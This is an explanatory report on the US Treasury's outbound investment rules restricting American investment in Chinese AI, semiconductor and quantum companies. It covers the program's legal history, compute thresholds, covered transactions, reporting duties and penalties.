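# The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program and its limits on investment in Chinese AI

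## Why the United States restricts investment in Chinese AI, and how the program was built

The Outbound Investment Security Program (the Outbound program) is the US Treasury's system for restricting investment by Americans in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, semiconductors or quantum technology. Its current regulations, Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing them with Part 851 (the 2026 proposal), which is open for comment until 7 December 2026 and is not yet binding.

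The current rule bars US persons from some deals ("prohibited" transactions) and requires them to report others to the Treasury ("notifiable" transactions). A US person is a citizen or permanent resident, an entity under US law, including its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. US persons are also responsible for any foreign company or fund they control (a "controlled foreign entity"). The rule applies only to covered transactions, which are listed types of deals such as buying equity or forming a joint venture. The company on the other side must be a covered foreign person, meaning one that has specified ties to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and does work the rule names.

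Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or allowed without a report, and a wrong decision can bring penalties later. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the draft that became the current rule, states that the department would not review deals case by case or issue licenses, though an investor can ask for an exemption in the national interest. By contrast, the government reviews individual foreign purchases of American businesses through the interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can restrict them or attach conditions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains.

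### Why restrict money

Joe Biden gave his reasons for the program in the order that created it, Executive Order 14105, the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). He worried mainly about the "intangible benefits" that come with American investors: prestige, help with running the company, introductions to other financiers and skilled recruits, access to markets, and an easier time raising the next round. The money itself mattered less, because a Chinese start-up that loses an American backer can often raise the same sum from someone else. In its 2024 draft, the Treasury likewise described US investments as often worth more than the capital alone.

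The order does not estimate how much more American investors offer Chinese companies than other investors do, and the argument for the restriction depends on that difference. If founders in Beijing can get equally good advice and contacts from Chinese or European funds, the restriction deprives American investors of returns while doing China little harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, some business groups supported the program's tailored design but similarly feared that foreign firms might take any market share Americans lost in China.

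The case for restricting investment also depends on a link between commercial technology and the Chinese military, since an AI start-up may have only civilian customers. Biden found that "countries of concern" (the order names only China) remove the barriers between their civilian and military sectors, and that progress in chips, quantum technology and AI could help them build better weapons and break codes. The US Treasury added that such a government seeks to direct companies to obtain useful technologies and to compel them to hand them over. On this view, a foreign investor cannot tell whether a Chinese AI company is dangerous by looking at its customers.

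Export controls already covered American chips and know-how, and CFIUS covered Chinese purchases in the United States. Neither was designed for American venture capitalists who fund a Chinese company and then coach its founders. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explained the concern to the Associated Press in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026): "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can."

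The emphasis on intangible benefits explains why the current rule generally lets Americans buy publicly traded shares in a Chinese AI company that they could not back privately. Someone who buys listed shares through a broker gives the company no advice or introductions. Some members of Congress object that portfolio investment also supports Chinese firms in strategic sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service, which itself lists the exemptions for passive investment among the issues Congress may want to examine.

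Biden's officials called this sort of policy "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government strictly guards the few technologies that matter most for security and leaves other trade and investment alone. The order fits that description fairly well. It covers three sectors and one country, and in the same text Biden called open investment a cornerstone of US economic policy. AI is hard to restrict this narrowly, though, because so much ordinary software now contains it. Under the current rule, whether an AI system is covered depends on what it is for and on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

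### The "reverse CFIUS" bills

The idea began in Congress, in a broader form, when lawmakers started looking at outbound investment in 2016. The bill that became the 2018 law strengthening CFIUS originally covered outbound investment, but its drafters dropped that part, according to the Atlantic Council. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to business pressure. Congress tightened export controls instead.

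In May 2021 Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, tried again with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and four other senators. Their National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (US Congress, *To require reviews of United States investment in foreign countries*, 2021) was nicknamed "reverse CFIUS" because it would have set up an outbound counterpart to CFIUS. According to Rhodium Group's *An Outbound Investment Screening* (2022), an interagency committee under the US Trade Representative would have reviewed American businesses' deals in countries of concern when "national critical capabilities" were at stake.

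The House included outbound review in its large competition bill, but the Senate left it out of its own. Cornyn and Casey offered negotiators a compromise on 13 June 2022. Sidley's *Senators introduce compromise proposal regarding review of outbound investment* (2022) describes a committee with authority to review, mitigate or prohibit certain activities. A later summary, C4ISRNET's *Congress may tighten scrutiny of US investment in defense technologies* (2022), says the committee could negotiate or order safeguards itself and recommend stronger action to the president. Under either description, officials would have reviewed a great many deals individually. In *Lawmakers Continue Push for Review of Outbound Investments* (2022), the law firm Morrison Foerster called the mechanism unprecedented and thought it increasingly likely to pass.

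The bill did not pass. Supporters reintroduced it in the House as the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023* (US Congress, 2023), but by then Casey and Cornyn were promoting a milder bill, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act of 2023, which they discussed in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Bolstering American Economic Statecraft* (2023). The Senate had already taken the milder approach in its defense bill of 27 July 2023, which contained bipartisan language on notification of outbound investments, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New executive order seeks to regulate certain outbound investments* notes. Under a pure notification system, the investor tells the government about the deal and goes ahead with it.

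Other members wanted outright bans in key sectors, or sanctions on named Chinese companies. None of these proposals became law at the time. Thirteen days after the Senate vote, Biden acted without Congress.

### From the order to the current rule

Executive Order 14105, signed on 9 August 2023, combined a notification requirement with sector bans and dropped the proposed committee that would have reviewed each deal. It directed the Treasury to write the detailed rules in consultation with the Commerce Department. Investors would have to report deals in technologies that "may contribute" to the threat to US national security. The order banned deals in technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance a country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

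The Treasury published an advance notice with its first ideas on the same day and received 60 comment letters, many from business associations. Most commenters wanted clearer definitions and a narrow scope. It issued a full draft on 21 June 2024 and the final rule on 28 October 2024, according to the Treasury's chronology. The rule took effect almost seventeen months after the order.

The Treasury rejected some of industry's requests. According to the law firm Steptoe, it refused to exempt small deals, give advisory opinions on whether a given deal was covered, or publish a database of covered foreign persons. Those refusals matter more in a system without licensing, because the investor bears the risk of misreading the rule.

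The Treasury's Office of Investment Security runs the program. Meena R. Sharma, its director for policy and international relations, is the contact named on both the 2024 draft and the 2026 proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds the rulemaking power.

### The emergency behind the program

Biden had no outbound investment law to rely on, so he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains, IEEPA lets a president declare that an "unusual and extraordinary threat" exists. The president may then forbid anyone under US jurisdiction to acquire property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, or to exercise rights over it. This clearly covers a stake in a Chinese start-up. His order let the Treasury issue subpoenas, void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell, and refer possible crimes to the attorney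 general.

The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year. Biden renewed it in August 2024, and Donald Trump renewed it in 2025 and again on 3 August 2026, though his administration has dropped much of Biden's policy. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) keeps Biden's reasoning almost intact, including the point about intangible benefits.

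The program was more stable than its legal basis guaranteed. Any president could have ended it by letting an August deadline pass, or changed its scope with a new order. Steptoe thinks Congress wanted a statute mainly so that the program's existence would not depend entirely on the executive's discretion.

### Trump's review and the COINS Act

The current rule was less than three weeks old when Trump took office. On 21 February 2025 he issued the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), which ordered a review of Biden's order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the review was to consider "new or expanded restrictions" on investment in China, and the administration would also look at particular sources of money, such as university endowments. A passage quoted by Daily Torch (2025), an advocacy site, lists biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace, advanced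 manufacturing and directed energy as sectors under consideration beyond Biden's three, and mentions possible IEEPA sanctions. The memorandum did not change the current rule.

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. DLA Piper's *US Congress finalizes 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes the bill as a compromise between House and Senate versions, after several bipartisan attempts to widen the program. The House passed it by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to PLANADVISER's *Trump Signs $900B Defense Bill Limiting Investments in Chinese Tech*. Those margins are weak evidence of support for limiting outbound investment, since members were voting on a $900 billion defense bill, and Congress passes a version of that bill every year.

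The act keeps the two tiers and the main types of covered transaction. It also expands the program in two directions:

- **Countries.** Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro join China. Trump's memorandum had singled out the same five, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Presidential Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* shows. Lawyers at several firms expect little practical effect, because US sanctions already block most investment there.
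- **Sectors.** High-performance computing and supercomputing join the list, as do hypersonic systems. The Treasury may add further technologies after consulting Congress and the public.

Congress left the technical thresholds to the Treasury, which must issue regulations within 450 days of enactment, by 13 March 2027. Until it does, the current rule applies in full. The act also gives industry much of what the Treasury refused it in 2024. It provides for an exemption for small deals and for non-binding advice on whether a deal is covered, and it permits but does not require a public database. It also requires the Treasury to set up a formal process for finding deals that investors should have reported but did not.

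A separate part of the act revives the old sanctions idea by letting the president bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the shares or debt of Chinese companies with significant operations in defense or surveillance. The Skadden lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues doubt that this adds anything to the president's existing powers under IEEPA (*US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*).

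US Congress' *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025) authorizes $150 million for each of two fiscal years, though Congress must still appropriate the money. It also lets the Treasury and Commerce hire outside the usual civil service procedures. Egan and colleagues found that the Treasury's request at the time was for seven new staff and less than $10 million. The workload has also been modest so far. In its 2026 proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the US Treasury counts about 100 notifications in the first 21 months.

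The program is statutory, but the COINS Act expires in December 2032, seven years after enactment, and Congress will then have to decide whether to renew it. *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls* nonetheless calls the program a "permanent, statutory pillar" of national security (Sussman, 2026).

Egan and colleagues also thought the act mostly codified the existing program, and they did not expect the Treasury to depart far from the existing regulations. But the Treasury's 2026 proposal would do so by banning investment in Chinese developers of any AI system and dropping the current distinctions by use and training compute. The proposal renames an AI system an "SI system" (for "super intelligence"), though the term does not imply superhuman ability. It would also cover biotechnology, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to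 Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains.

In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud credit the House Select Committee on China with pushing for the COINS Act. They take Bessent's broad proposed bans as a sign that competition over technology limits how far Trump will go in deals with Beijing. The proposal came a month after Trump and Xi Jinping extended their trade truce into January, a truce that Goujon and Bouchaud already considered shaky.

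## Which AI, chip and quantum work makes a company off limits or reportable

Under the current rule, an American who wants to invest in a Chinese AI company must find out what its systems are for and how much computation was used to train them, because either can make the deal prohibited or reportable. The investor must also check US government blacklists, since a listing can turn a reportable deal into a prohibited one. The 2026 proposal would ban AI deals regardless of the systems' use or training computation.

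### What counts as developing an AI system

The US Treasury's current rule defines "AI system" very broadly. It covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system must take in data to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to reach its output. The definition also covers any software, hardware, application or tool that runs "in whole or in part" on such a system. A phone app built on a language model and a warehouse robot that recognizes boxes therefore both qualify. The Treasury took the wording from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump has since revoked that order, but this doesn't affect the definition because the rule states it in full.

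Some commenters objected that this definition covered ordinary commercial products. The Treasury kept it and relied on the word "develop" to narrow the rule. To develop something is to engage in any stage before serial production, such as design, prototype testing or "substantive modification". A company that puts someone else's model into its product does not develop an AI system unless it also does such work on the model itself. Substantive modification includes improving or repurposing a model's performance and removing its safeguards, but not routine maintenance.

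The rules also exempt companies that customize or fine-tune an outside model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese bank could adapt a model to answer its employees' questions without becoming a covered foreign person, but it could not rely on the exception if it sold the adapted model. The exception does not apply to military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, or to digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.

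### Uses that lead to a ban or a report

The rule bans a covered transaction if the Chinese company develops an AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if it intends the system for such a use, whatever its design. Military use includes weapons targeting, combat simulation, and logistics and maintenance for combat systems.

Two groups of uses require only a report:

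- **Military and surveillance uses by design.** The developers built the system with one of the uses above in view, but not exclusively for it, and the company does not intend to put it to that use.
- **Security tools and robots.** The company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (breaking into a network to find its weaknesses) or the control of robotic systems.

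For the first group, an investor has to distinguish a system designed exclusively for the army from one designed partly with the army in mind, and then work out what the company intends. Commenters said this would be difficult, and the Treasury acknowledged that design intent "may not always be easy to ascertain", especially in young start-ups. It suggested looking at the developer's funding, customers, training data and test results, among other things. One commenter proposed covering any system that "may be used" for the listed purposes, which would have meant investors didn't have to judge intent but made far more deals reportable.

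The Treasury's draft seemed to treat features such as image recognition and location tracking as proof of a mass-surveillance purpose, which would have covered many commercial products. The Treasury partly relaxed this in the final text, clarifying that these features are only examples of what could contribute to such a purpose.

Commenters asked Treasury to exempt medical and automotive robotic systems. Treasury considered exempting robots used in direct patient care or those with little autonomy, but decided against it because the government would know less about deals in technology with both civilian and military uses. An investment in a Chinese maker of AI-controlled surgical robots is therefore reportable. Rhodium Group notes that the current rule does not define "control of robotic systems".

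Under the 2026 proposal, investors would no longer need to sort AI companies by use. The new "SI system" category would cover anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, according to Rhodium Group. The surgical-robot deal would change from reportable to banned.

### The compute lines

The current rule also sets three limits on training compute, which apply even if a system has no sensitive use:

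- **Above 10^25 operations:** the deal is prohibited.
- **Above 10^24 operations, using primarily biological sequence data** (such as DNA or protein sequences): the deal is prohibited.
- **Above 10^23 operations:** the deal is notifiable, unless one of the bans applies.

Researchers commonly estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only those "active" ones.

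DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That amount of compute is about 33 times the reporting threshold and a third of the threshold for the general ban. On compute alone, an investment in DeepSeek would be reportable but legal. To reach the ban threshold with the same number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used.

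Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released a newer model, GLM-5, in February 2026. The company says the model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 6.8 × 10^24, which is closer to the ban but still below it. A model with only 7 billion parameters reaches the reporting line after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

### Why the Treasury chose these numbers

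In June 2024 the Treasury proposed 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 as possible reporting thresholds, and it also offered alternatives for the bans. According to its summary of the comments, nobody expressed a preference among the three reporting thresholds. One commenter wanted restrictions to start at 10^26, ten times the highest of them. Others asked the Treasury to explain its choice and align it with other national security policies on AI. A few wanted to drop the reportable uses and rely on technical criteria, which an investor might find easier to check than a company's intentions.

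The Treasury chose the lowest threshold, 10^23, explaining that it would capture models at the lower end of the large-scale systems then available. It said it had also considered how many publicly known Chinese models the rule would affect. A low threshold makes sense for a reporting requirement, which is meant to show the government where money is going. However, this reasoning ties the number to the Chinese models of 2024. The Treasury expected the thresholds to need changing, and the rule requires it to reassess them periodically.

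Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk," which gives its developer extra safety duties. The Treasury uses the same number as a threshold for banning investment, but the EU law does not restrict investment.

American measures have more often used 10^26:

- **Biden's 2023 AI order** required developers to report on models above that level. Trump revoked it in January 2025.
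- **A Commerce Department export rule** of January 2025 controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models at 10^26 operations or more, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.
- **California's frontier AI law** has applied to developers of models above 10^26 since January 2026, and remains in force.

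A threshold of 10^26 training operations covers only the developers of the very largest models. It would be of little use for monitoring investment in China if GLM-5 is typical of Chinese models, since training GLM-5 took less than a tenth as many operations.

### What training compute misses

A company can make a capable model with little compute of its own by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. To account for this, the US Treasury counts the compute used to train both models. When a developer combines several smaller models, the Treasury adds up the compute used to train each. A small Chinese model distilled from an American model that took more than 10^25 operations to train would therefore put its developer over the threshold at which US investment is banned.

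That closes the gap in principle, but an investor may be unable to calculate the total. Leading American companies often keep their training compute secret, and a Chinese start-up has little reason to disclose that it used a competitor's model to train its own. The same accounting can also produce odd results for small companies. A start-up that substantively modifies DeepSeek-V3 and sells the result seems to have to count the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train the original, even if its own work took a few days on rented chips.

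Developers keep training a model after its first, largest stage, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers on practice tasks. The rule's limits apply to all training compute, but the simple formula omits this later training when the published token count covers only the first stage. The omission could matter for GLM-5, which would pass 10^25 if its further training were half as large as the first stage.

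Computation used to run a model does not count toward the rule's compute thresholds. Many recent models do better on hard problems if they can produce long chains of reasoning first, or if several copies work on the same task. Two companies could train models with the same compute and get quite different results, depending on how much compute they use to run them. The Treasury recognized in 2024 that better measures of capability might appear, and said it would consider them for later versions of the rule.

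### The argument over a flat ban

The 2026 proposal drops compute thresholds instead of adjusting them. Rhodium Group attributes this to a recognition that AI is moving too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. This explanation has merit. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a model that would have exceeded a fixed threshold in one year can fall below it a few years later. As chips get cheaper, fairly ordinary models also begin to exceed the reporting threshold.

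A flat ban would also be easier to apply in some cases. An investor considering a stake in a company like DeepSeek would not have to estimate the size of its training runs or guess its intentions.

But the weaknesses of a fixed threshold do not by themselves justify banning investment in every AI developer. The Treasury could lower the thresholds, update them more often or combine them with tests of what a model can do. In 2024 it wanted to avoid "broadly capturing" companies whose AI was only for consumers or for other civilian purposes without security consequences. A ban covering any AI system would defeat that aim, because it would apply to a Chinese developer of photo-editing software as well as a developer of targeting systems, and to much of the robotics industry.

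The government would also lose information if nearly all covered AI deals became illegal, because few would be left to report. It learns from these reports which Chinese AI companies attract American money, and the Treasury refused to exempt medical robots because it wanted to keep track of such deals.

The ban would still depend on what "develop" means. If the final version keeps the current meaning, a company that only uses an outside model would not be covered, and investors' lawyers would spend much of their time working out how much a company can modify a model before that counts as developing one. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told the Associated Press that the new rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk."

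The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), describes the changes to the covered technologies and countries as "modest", while WilmerHale calls the proposal a major expansion. For AI, WilmerHale's description fits better, because the proposal would keep the existing framework of bans and reports, as Wiley says, but remove the distinctions that currently keep many AI companies out of it.

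### Chips, quantum technology and the new sectors

Under the current rule, less advanced chip work usually makes an investment reportable, much as with AI, while any of the listed quantum activities makes it prohibited. The chart in Pillsbury's *prohibited and notifiable transactions* therefore has "None" in the column for reportable quantum work.

| Chinese company's work | Banned | Reportable |
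|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chips that meet the export-control performance line for advanced chips; chips designed to run at or below 4.5 kelvin | Other chips |
| Chip fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 or more layers; DRAM memory at 18 nanometers or below; some chips made with special materials or for extreme cold | Other chips |
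| Chip packaging | Advanced packaging, which places chips side by side on a shared base or stacks them | Other packaging |
| Chip-making tools | Design software; front-end equipment for volume production; equipment for volume advanced packaging; items exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
| Supercomputers | Machines above a set processing power within a set volume | None |
| Quantum computers | All, along with critical components | None |
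| Quantum sensors | Those for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | None |
| Quantum networks | Those for linking quantum computers, for secure communications, or for the uses in the row above | None |

Semiconductor companies objected to reporting deals that involved older chips, which anyone can buy. The Treasury replied that such chips could still strengthen a country's military or surveillance capabilities, and that American backing was especially valuable in an industry where expertise is hard to acquire.

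The 2026 proposal would ban more of this work. Rhodium Group lists high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors), radiation-hardened chips and inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, an older method of printing circuits than extreme ultraviolet lithography. The ban on gallium-based chips would extend to developing silicon carbide and other compound semiconductors. The proposal would also ban work on optical components that carry data as light in AI data centers. Work on connections for high-performance computing and on equipment for testing chips or making older ones would be reportable.

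The Treasury also proposes adding biotechnology to the sectors that the COINS Act requires. According to WilmerHale, the proposed ban covers the use of biological systems to make drugs, vaccines, biofuels, explosives or dangerous toxins, as well as brain-computer interfaces and biomanufacturing equipment. Rhodium Group also lists sequencing technology and laboratory automation. The Treasury's reasons include the spread of biological weapons and risks to American supply chains, according to Wiley.

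Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start with reporting requirements for biotechnology, to learn about the industry, and to ban at most a few activities with clear military potential. That was the approach it took to AI in 2024. Instead, the proposed biotechnology bans mostly lack technical limits, so a company making an ordinary medicine could fall under the same prohibition as one developing a toxin.

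### How a blacklist turns a report into a ban

If a Chinese company does work that would make a deal reportable and is on certain US government lists, the current rule bans the deal. These lists include the Commerce Department's Entity List and Military End User List, and the Treasury's lists of sanctioned persons and Chinese military-industrial companies. The ban also covers designated terrorist organizations, companies at least half owned by sanctioned persons, and companies that meet Commerce's definition of a military-intelligence end user even if no list names them.

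GLM-5's estimated compute would make a covered transaction with its developer, Zhipu, reportable. But the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so the transaction would be banned while the listing stands. A listing alone does not bring a company under the outbound rule, so a listed furniture maker that does no AI, chip or quantum work is outside it, though sanctions or export controls may still apply.

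The 2026 proposal would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that created it, and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. Rhodium Group says it would also be enough for one of the target's affiliates or subsidiaries to be listed. The change would matter most for chips, where many deals would otherwise only have to be reported. Investments in AI developers would be banned whether or not the Pentagon had listed the developers.

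## Which deals count, how to report them, and what happens when investors do not

Whether the rule covers a deal depends on who is investing, how closely the company receiving the investment is tied to China, and what type of deal it is. If the rule applies, the company's work determines whether the deal is banned or must be reported.

### Who has to comply

An American firm cannot avoid the US Treasury's current rule by investing through a foreign subsidiary. A US person counts as controlling a foreign entity if they hold more than half of its voting shares or board votes, are its general partner or managing member, or, if it is a pooled fund, are its investment adviser. A California firm that manages a Cayman Islands fund therefore controls it, even if nearly all the money comes from other people.

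Control also passes down a chain of companies. Suppose an American firm owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 51% of a Chinese fund. The rule attributes the full 51% to the American firm, so the firm counts as controlling the fund, although its economic share is only about 31%. If the firm owned just 50% of the Singapore company, the rule would attribute half of the 51% to it, and it would not control the fund.

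The American parent must report its controlled entity's notifiable deals as if they were its own and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. The Treasury judges those steps by looking at whether the parent signed a compliance agreement with that entity, used its votes, trained staff and audited its internal controls.

A foreign firm that no American controls may invest freely, but Americans who run it may not help it make prohibited deals. An American partner at a Hong Kong venture fund breaks the rule if she approves a deal that she knows would be illegal for an American. She can avoid this by recusing herself, which means she doesn't make a recommendation, review or sign the documents, or negotiate with the target company. She may still approve a notifiable deal, and under the current rule nobody has to report it.

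### What makes a company Chinese

A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. The principal place of business is where managers direct the company. Many Chinese start-ups have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, but the holding company still counts as Chinese if the founders run it from Beijing.

A company based elsewhere also counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies together hold at least half of its shares, voting rights or board votes. So does any company that it at least half owns. Chinese citizens count wherever they live, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. A Chinese engineer with a US green card can therefore own a Singapore start-up without making it Chinese, but one with only a Singapore work visa cannot.

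The program also covers companies that are not Chinese but depend on a Chinese company that does listed work. The foreign company must hold shares, voting rights or a board seat in the Chinese one, or have a contractual right to direct it. It becomes a covered foreign person if more than 50% of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or goes through the Chinese company. If it has several such holdings, the investor adds together the amounts from each, leaving out any under $50,000 a year.

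The expense tests matter most for start-ups, which often have no profits and little revenue. A company with its head office in Singapore and most of its engineers in a Beijing subsidiary could meet the operating expenses test before it had sold anything. Investors must use audited accounts if the company has them, but can use a good-faith estimate if there are no accounts or independent appraisal.

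### The covered deals and the exceptions

The current rule covers these types of deals:

- buying shares, or an interest that can turn into shares, such as a convertible note;
- converting such an interest into shares, if the investor acquired it on or after 2 January 2025;
- lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors;
- buying, leasing or developing assets in China to set up a business that does listed work, or to move an existing Chinese business into such work;
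- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, that will do listed work;
- investing as a limited partner (someone who supplies money but does not manage it) in a foreign fund that the investor knows will probably back Chinese AI, chip or quantum companies, if the fund then makes a covered deal.

The rule does not cover ordinary loans, even if the borrower pledges shares as collateral. But a lender that seizes the shares after a default acquires equity, which may be a covered deal.

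The rule also does not cover advice. One commenter argued in 2024 that the Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks, which the emergency law behind the program gave it no power to do. The Treasury replied that giving a company such access is not a covered transaction. So an American may coach a Chinese founder and introduce her to customers as long as no covered investment comes with the help, even though these are the benefits that worried Biden. This fits the theory that investors provide such benefits because they own part of the company, but the rule does not stop anyone willing to provide them without a stake.

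The program exempts several kinds of deals in which the investor supplies little besides money. Americans may buy publicly traded securities on any exchange in any country, and shares in US-registered index and mutual funds. They may commit up to $2 million as a limited partner in a fund that backs Chinese AI companies, or more if a binding contract bars the fund from using their money for a banned or reportable deal. Derivatives are also exempt if they give no right to equity or to a covered company's assets.

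An investor loses these exceptions by obtaining rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder, such as the right to appoint a director. The standard protections include a veto over the sale of nearly all of the company's assets and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution.

Other exceptions depend on the purpose or timing of the deal:

- An American may buy out every Chinese owner of a company, provided that it is no longer a covered foreign person afterward.
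- A parent may keep funding a foreign subsidiary's listed work if the subsidiary was already doing it before 2 January 2025.
- A fund investor may pay money that it had bound itself to provide before that date.
- Employees may receive shares or options as part of their pay.

According to ABC News, the 2026 proposal would add a minimum size, applying only to investments of more than $50,000, and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

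### The separate ban on some listed shares

Some Chinese stocks are still illegal for Americans to buy, despite the exception for public securities. A separate sanctions program bans Americans from buying publicly traded securities of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. In December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime, a facial-recognition company whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The ban depends only on the list, so investors do not have to work out what a company's AI is for or how much compute it used.

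The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces the military-industrial ban. In July 2025 it announced a settlement with an American brokerage that had reported its own violations of several sanctions programs, including this one. Linklaters' *OFAC Settlement Highlights China and Russia-related Investment Restrictions on U.S. Persons* (2025) notes that the office had never before announced violations of the ban.

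The two programs can treat the same company very differently. Being on the Commerce Department's Entity List can make a private stake in a Chinese AI developer illegal, but it does not stop Americans from buying the developer's shares on an exchange, which the military-industrial list prohibits.

### What an investor should have known

For most deals, the outbound rule applies only if the investor knew the facts that made the deal covered. The US Treasury defines knowledge to include actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, and "reason to know", which means that the investor could have found out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". An investor who asks no questions can therefore break the rule without actually knowing that the deal was covered.

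The Treasury considers what the investor asked the company, what contractual promises the investor sought, and whether the investor checked the company's answers against public information and commercial databases. It also looks for warning signs, such as evasive replies or a refusal to give assurances.

Investors complained that this would be hard in China. They said that much of the relevant information is proprietary, that the public material is often extensive and not in English, and that venture capital deals can close quickly. Some asked for a safe harbor, a fixed set of steps that would protect them from penalties. Others wanted the Treasury to say that they would not be responsible if a company lied to them.

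The Treasury refused the safe harbor and would not prescribe a list of questions. It added a clause promising to consider all relevant circumstances, including, it said, obstacles to investigating a company. It said investors need not obtain *all* public information, but it rejected judging them only on information they already had, because this could encourage "purposeful blindness".

The complaint has some merit, because an investor can usually find out where a company is registered but can't independently measure how much compute it used to train a model. If there are no warning signs, the Treasury suggests getting a contractual assurance on such questions. The assurance is evidence that the investor made an effort, but the Treasury may still find that effort insufficient.

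### How to report a deal

An investor must report a notifiable deal through an online portal within 30 days of completion. For most deals, completion is the earliest date on which any interest or right passes to the investor. For a limited partner, it is the date the fund acquires its interest in the Chinese company.

The report must identify the investor, the Chinese company and their owners, and include ownership charts. It must give the deal's value, the commercial reason for it, and the stake and board seats the investor will have. It must also name the company's managers and describe its listed work and known customers. The investor's chief executive or another authorized person certifies that the information is accurate, and the investor keeps the supporting documents for ten years. The Treasury generally keeps the information confidential, but may share it with Congress, other agencies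 and allied governments.

The investor does not need to wait for permission and may receive only an automatic acknowledgment. The Treasury estimated that preparing a report would take 50 hours of lawyers' and managers' time at $221 to $290 an hour, or $11,050 to $14,500 per deal. If the investor also needed ten hours to understand the rule and 40 for extra research, the total could reach $29,000, which is a large sum for a small seed investment.

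An investor that learns only after closing that a deal was covered must report it within 30 days of learning this, even if the rule prohibits the deal. The Treasury can still find that the investor should have known earlier. Because the report is compulsory, it generally does not earn the credit that the Treasury gives for voluntary self-disclosure.

The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in 21 months from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, according to its 2026 proposal. In 2024 it had calculated the rule's cost using a figure of 318 notifications a year, or about 560 over 21 months. It described that figure as a theoretical maximum because it assumed that every potentially covered deal would be notifiable. The low number could mean that Americans made fewer such deals, that many qualified for exceptions, or that some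 investors did not report. The proposal does not distinguish between these explanations, though it says the Treasury has been watching for deals that were potentially prohibited or that investors failed to report.

### Penalties and the first fine

The maximum penalty for a civil violation is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the deal. The fixed sum rises with inflation and was $377,700 under the U.S. Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* for 2025. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell its stake.

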